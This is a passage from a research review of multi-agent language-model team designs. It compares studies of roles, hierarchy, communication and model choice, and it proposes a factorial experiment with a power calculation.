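The choice of model mattered most by far. Roles and memory filters each made a difference of 2 to 6 points, and on HumanEval the loss from random roles appears to be five problems out of 128. Stopping early hardly affected accuracy on GSM-Hard, but the team that always ran to the end cost 43% more. The baseline for model choice is harsh, though, because a random choice sometimes picks a weak model, while a designer without a routing program would use the best one every time.

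In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) set out to cross three factors in teams that design software: central or shared authority, identical or specialised roles, and cooperative or adversarial behaviour. But the twelve variants they ran didn't fill the eight combinations evenly, so they could only compare pairs. Three language models graded the designs on a five-point scale.

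In this study, a bad structure lowered the score far more than a good one raised it. Merging three independent designs lowered it by up to 0.86 compared with a single call, partly because the merging agent compressed about 25,000 tokens into 5,000. Having a different model review the design raised the score by 0.11 over a review by the same model, and a panel of three specialist reviewers raised it by 0.07. The best variant, which had a stern reviewer that demanded complete rewrites, scored 4.64, while a single call scored 4.51 at a fifth of the cost.

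Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of coordinating teams of up to 256 agents. In one, a coordinator assigned the roles and the other agents worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, read everything their predecessors had finished and chose their own roles. A language model graded the results, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second way scored about 14% higher. But it changed the order, the roles and what each agent could read, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these changes. In a smaller test, the effect of roles depended on the model. Choosing their own roles helped Claude agents slightly (+3.5%) and hurt GLM-5 agents (−9.6%).

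*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) crosses two communication patterns with two kinds of persona, using only DeepSeek-V3, but it measures how varied the ideas are, not whether they are right. Orogat and colleagues varied roles and communication graphs in separate experiments, so their results can't show whether the two interact.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary structure, roles and communication in every combination and measure accuracy. A basic version would need only eight teams. For the parcel-shipping task, each team would have either one or three solvers, and a checker that is given either a job title or a procedure and reads either only the totals or the full working.

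Everything else would have to stay fixed. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a comparison of flat and hierarchical teams, is a good example. Both forms use the same roles, prompts, tools and data, and for each test case the same model fills a given role in both. All eight teams should also get the same questions, number of tokens and amount of prompt tuning. Comparing them with a single agent and a vote, each given the same token budget and tuning, would show whether any of the eight teams is worth building.

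The experiment would need many questions, because interactions are harder to measure than average effects. Suppose accuracy is around 60%, each team answers $n$ questions and the results are independent. The average effect of one factor compares four teams with the other four, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.12/n}$. An interaction between two factors is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.48/n}$. This is twice as large, so measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many questions. With 200 questions, the standard errors are 2.4 points for an average effect and 4.9 for an interaction. Using the same questions for every team would reduce both somewhat.

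Since the effect of roles seems to depend on the model, model strength would be a sensible fourth factor. Testing a strong and a weak model doubles the number of teams to 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) shows how to run half of such a design. Eight well-chosen combinations of four factors are enough to estimate each factor's average effect without confusing it with interactions between pairs of factors. But in the half design, an interaction between structure and roles would look the same as one between communication and the model, so a study of how the three routes depend on each other would have to run all 16 teams.
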